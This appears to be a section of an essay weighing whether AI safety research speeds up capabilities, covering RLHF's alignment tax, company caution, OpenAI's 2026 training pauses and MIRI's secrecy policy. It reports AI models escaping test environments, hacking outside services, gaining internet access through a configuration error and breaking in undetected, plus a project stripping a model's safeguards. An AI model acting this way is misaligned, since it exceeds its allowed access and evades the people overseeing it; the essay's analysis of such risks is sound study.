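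One commenter objected that both statements were extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can ever pursue both. A researcher could reject both statements and still refuse to work on anything likely to bring powerful AI forward by a month. The survey shows that few of these researchers wanted an absolute rule, but not how much acceleration they would accept.

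Another commenter doubted that RLHF has a negative alignment tax. People who rate a model's answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a company could ask them to reward only helpfulness. That would probably make the model more useful, since users often complain about refusals. The company would then be using RLHF without the part that makes the model safer. The reply was that in some techniques usefulness and safety can't be separated. If someone finds such a technique, its commercial value will help safety, but RLHF doesn't seem to be one.

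A third commenter pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. For example, suppose dangerous AI takes ten years to build and safe AI takes twelve. A technique that shortens both by a year has a negative alignment tax in the everyday sense, but safe AI still arrives two years after dangerous AI. The post's defenders accepted this and said they wanted techniques that would move developers towards building safe AI, rather than any capability gain that happens to come from alignment research.

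### When only cautious companies use a safeguard

Safeguards that cost something could even increase the danger, according to a 2026 argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its premise is that companies with better AI improve it faster, because good models attract investors and help with research. This is plausible now that AI does much of the companies' programming. But an early lead doesn't necessarily last. Anthropic started years after OpenAI and, by Schmied's account, had overtaken it by June 2026.

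The argument also assumes that caution slows a company down. Tests take computing power, failed tests mean retraining, and a careful company may turn down profitable work. After a dispute with the Department of Defense, the US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and this label kept federal contractors from using its products. The person making the argument thought the assumption that caution slows a company down was perhaps the weakest premise. Anthropic's success counts against it, although the company has also become less strict. In February 2026, it withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

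Hardly anyone would dispute the next premise, that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. The last premise is that, without strong laws, cautious companies adopt more of safety research's recommendations than reckless ones do. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, provides some evidence of this. It reports that a few companies adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards, and that the gap was widening.

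But companies can become more or less cautious over time. In August 2026, six months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still praised Anthropic's detailed safety framework but urged the company to restore its commitment. So research might lead different companies to adopt different safeguards, and the same company might not always fall behind.

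Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a safeguard increases the danger, because it also makes the cautious company safer. Let $q$ be the chance that the cautious company builds the most powerful AI first, $r_c$ the risk of catastrophe if it does, and $r_r$ the risk if a reckless company gets there first. The overall risk is

$$q r_c + (1-q)r_r.$$

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the size of the delay.

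| Situation | $q$ | $r_c$ | $r_r$ | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No new safeguard | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Only the cautious company adopts it, and loses a lot of time | 30% | 2% | 20% | 14.6% |
| Only the cautious company adopts it, and loses a little time | 45% | 2% | 20% | 11.9% |
| The law makes both companies adopt it | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5.0% |

In this example, a safeguard that only the cautious company adopts does more harm than good if it reduces $q$ below about 42 per cent. This is a real objection to safeguards that reduce $q$ a lot, but one that reduces it only slightly would pass the test. The recommendation drawn from the argument was to spend more on policy and lobbying, if possible without cutting research. That makes sense, because a law can require the safeguard only if somebody has developed it.

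### Would unfixed failures slow companies down?

catubc hoped that without outside safety research, companies would have to deal with the harm their models cause while it was still manageable. Some of OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on products continued. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

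In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

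So a visible failure can make a company pause, even when it causes little damage. But only OpenAI paused, and 11 days is less than half of the four weeks by which RLHF brought AGI forward, on Habryka's lowest figures. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to pause again as other problems emerged. But President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", so companies that didn't want to pause had little reason to expect the government to make them.

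The pause ended once OpenAI had a remedy. It tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. By November it also had a central system that could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. catubc could argue that these safeguards let the company return to building stronger models sooner. But OpenAI would almost certainly have thought of disconnecting its models from the internet even if every outside safety researcher had stopped work in 2024.

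A company also can't respond to a failure that nobody has noticed. Anthropic took from January to August 2026 to find a break-in by one of its models, even though it was looking for break-ins. With less research on monitoring, companies would probably find fewer failures and have fewer reasons to pause.

This could change if companies had to show that training was safe before they could continue. OpenAI proposed something like this during the September pause in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If governments enforced such a rule, a lack of safety research would hold companies up. Safety research would then speed up capabilities, but only by making it possible to meet the standard. Without an enforced rule, a company under pressure can lower the standard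 instead.

### Could safer models be more dangerous?

There is a more theoretical case for leaving problems unsolved. A company may accept a higher risk than the public would, because it gets the profits while everyone shares the danger. Suppose it will release a powerful system only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. If the chance is 3 per cent, the company holds the system back and the public faces no risk from it. If safety researchers then reduce the chance to 0.8 per cent, the company releases the system, and the public's risk rises from zero to 0.8 per cent even though the system is safer.

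This works only if the company would really have held the system back. Let $u$ be the chance that it would have released the system even at 3 per cent, for instance because a rival was about to release something similar. Without the research, the expected risk is $3u$ per cent. With it, the risk is 0.8 per cent, so the research reduces the danger if

$$3u > 0.8,$$

or if $u$ is above about 27 per cent. With a race under way and no law to stop a release, it is hard to be confident that $u$ is lower than that. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in just such a race. Its revised policy starts from the problem that one developer might stop to install safeguards while its competitors carried on.

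Stopping research is also hard to reverse. Researchers find other jobs, and the students they would have taught study something else. A funder who is unsure whether safety research helps can continue and stop later, but one who stops now may not be able to restart in time. This is a good reason not to stop because of a guess, but it doesn't justify ignoring strong evidence of harm.

catubc's other proposal was to take the research in-house. This would end the free gift, because companies would have to pay. They would presumably continue the work that improves their products, which they have the most reason to fund, and drop much of the work that protects only the public. The research that remained would be the kind most likely to help capabilities.

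### Keeping results private

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares announced that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal. Soares didn't know whether success would also help people build such systems, and he used two comparisons to explain why. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for an answer instead of a single rounded number, such as 1.41 and 1.42 for the square root of 2. Publishing this method makes errors easier to control but can't speed up ordinary calculations. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

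Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. If MIRI's ideas turned out like probability theory, publishing them might do harm, and it could take years to find out. Soares therefore favoured long delays before publication. He thought the danger was smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because new theory would then have little time to influence them.

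Soares also expected secrecy to help the research itself. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether these could help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. Greenblatt, by contrast, guessed that an end to publishing could halve progress on safety. Both could be right, since a small group working on vague new concepts may benefit from privacy, while people testing language models gain a lot from each other's code and results. Soares thought that outsiders would lose little by not seeing MIRI's half-finished ideas.

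According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would produce evidence about the effects of such a policy. It has produced little evidence that outsiders can use. If MIRI found something that would have sped up AI, nobody outside can tell how much time its silence saved. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute turned towards policy and public outreach because it had lost hope that technical research would succeed in time. Secrecy may not be to blame, since the problem was extremely hard and MIRI was small. One reader welcomed the change, reasoning that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities.

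The case for keeping particular ideas private is stronger. A researcher on LessWrong described finding ideas that, if true, anyone building AGI would eventually have to discover. Somebody else will publish such an idea sooner or later, so the researcher can keep quiet, continue thinking about its implications for safety, and discuss it openly once it is public. Inevitability, which people cite to excuse publishing, can therefore also be a reason to wait. The researcher preferred to decide case by case, but found this stressful and never learned whether the decisions were right.

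### Choosing topics with little spillover

Funders who can't make everyone stop and don't want to hide useful safeguards can still choose what to fund, but there may be no technical topic that is safe in every situation. A 2024 LessWrong post argued that people can misuse any advance in alignment. An obedient model will help a careless developer write code for a dangerous one. Interpretability can help developers understand what they are building and so improve it faster. A truthful model will give honest answers to questions about how to build unsafe AI.

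These examples show that we can't judge whether a project is harmless from its subject alone, though some subjects may still carry more risk than others. A better test would be to consider who is likely to use the result, what they would have done without it, and whether it improves general abilities. On that test, studying models that behave well only to please a grader looks better than making a coding agent more reliable, which companies already have a strong reason to do.

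A commenter on the 2024 post gave demonstrations of danger as examples of safer work. One was BadLlama, a project that removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models. Another commenter replied that the benefit depends on publication. A public demonstration can warn governments and other developers, but a private company with the same knowledge could use it to get round the safeguards. Keeping this kind of project secret could therefore remove most of its benefit without making it less dangerous.

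The reader who challenged Christiano over RLHF had a similar worry about research that deliberately creates misaligned models to study them, and compared it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to learn how they might evolve. Christiano answered that much of this work carries little risk, because a weak model that outwits an even weaker overseer is no threat to anyone outside the experiment. He took the danger more seriously when researchers train a model to find out how close it is to being able to cause a catastrophe. He wanted outsiders to oversee such work, partly because the people least worried about a risk are the most likely to take it.
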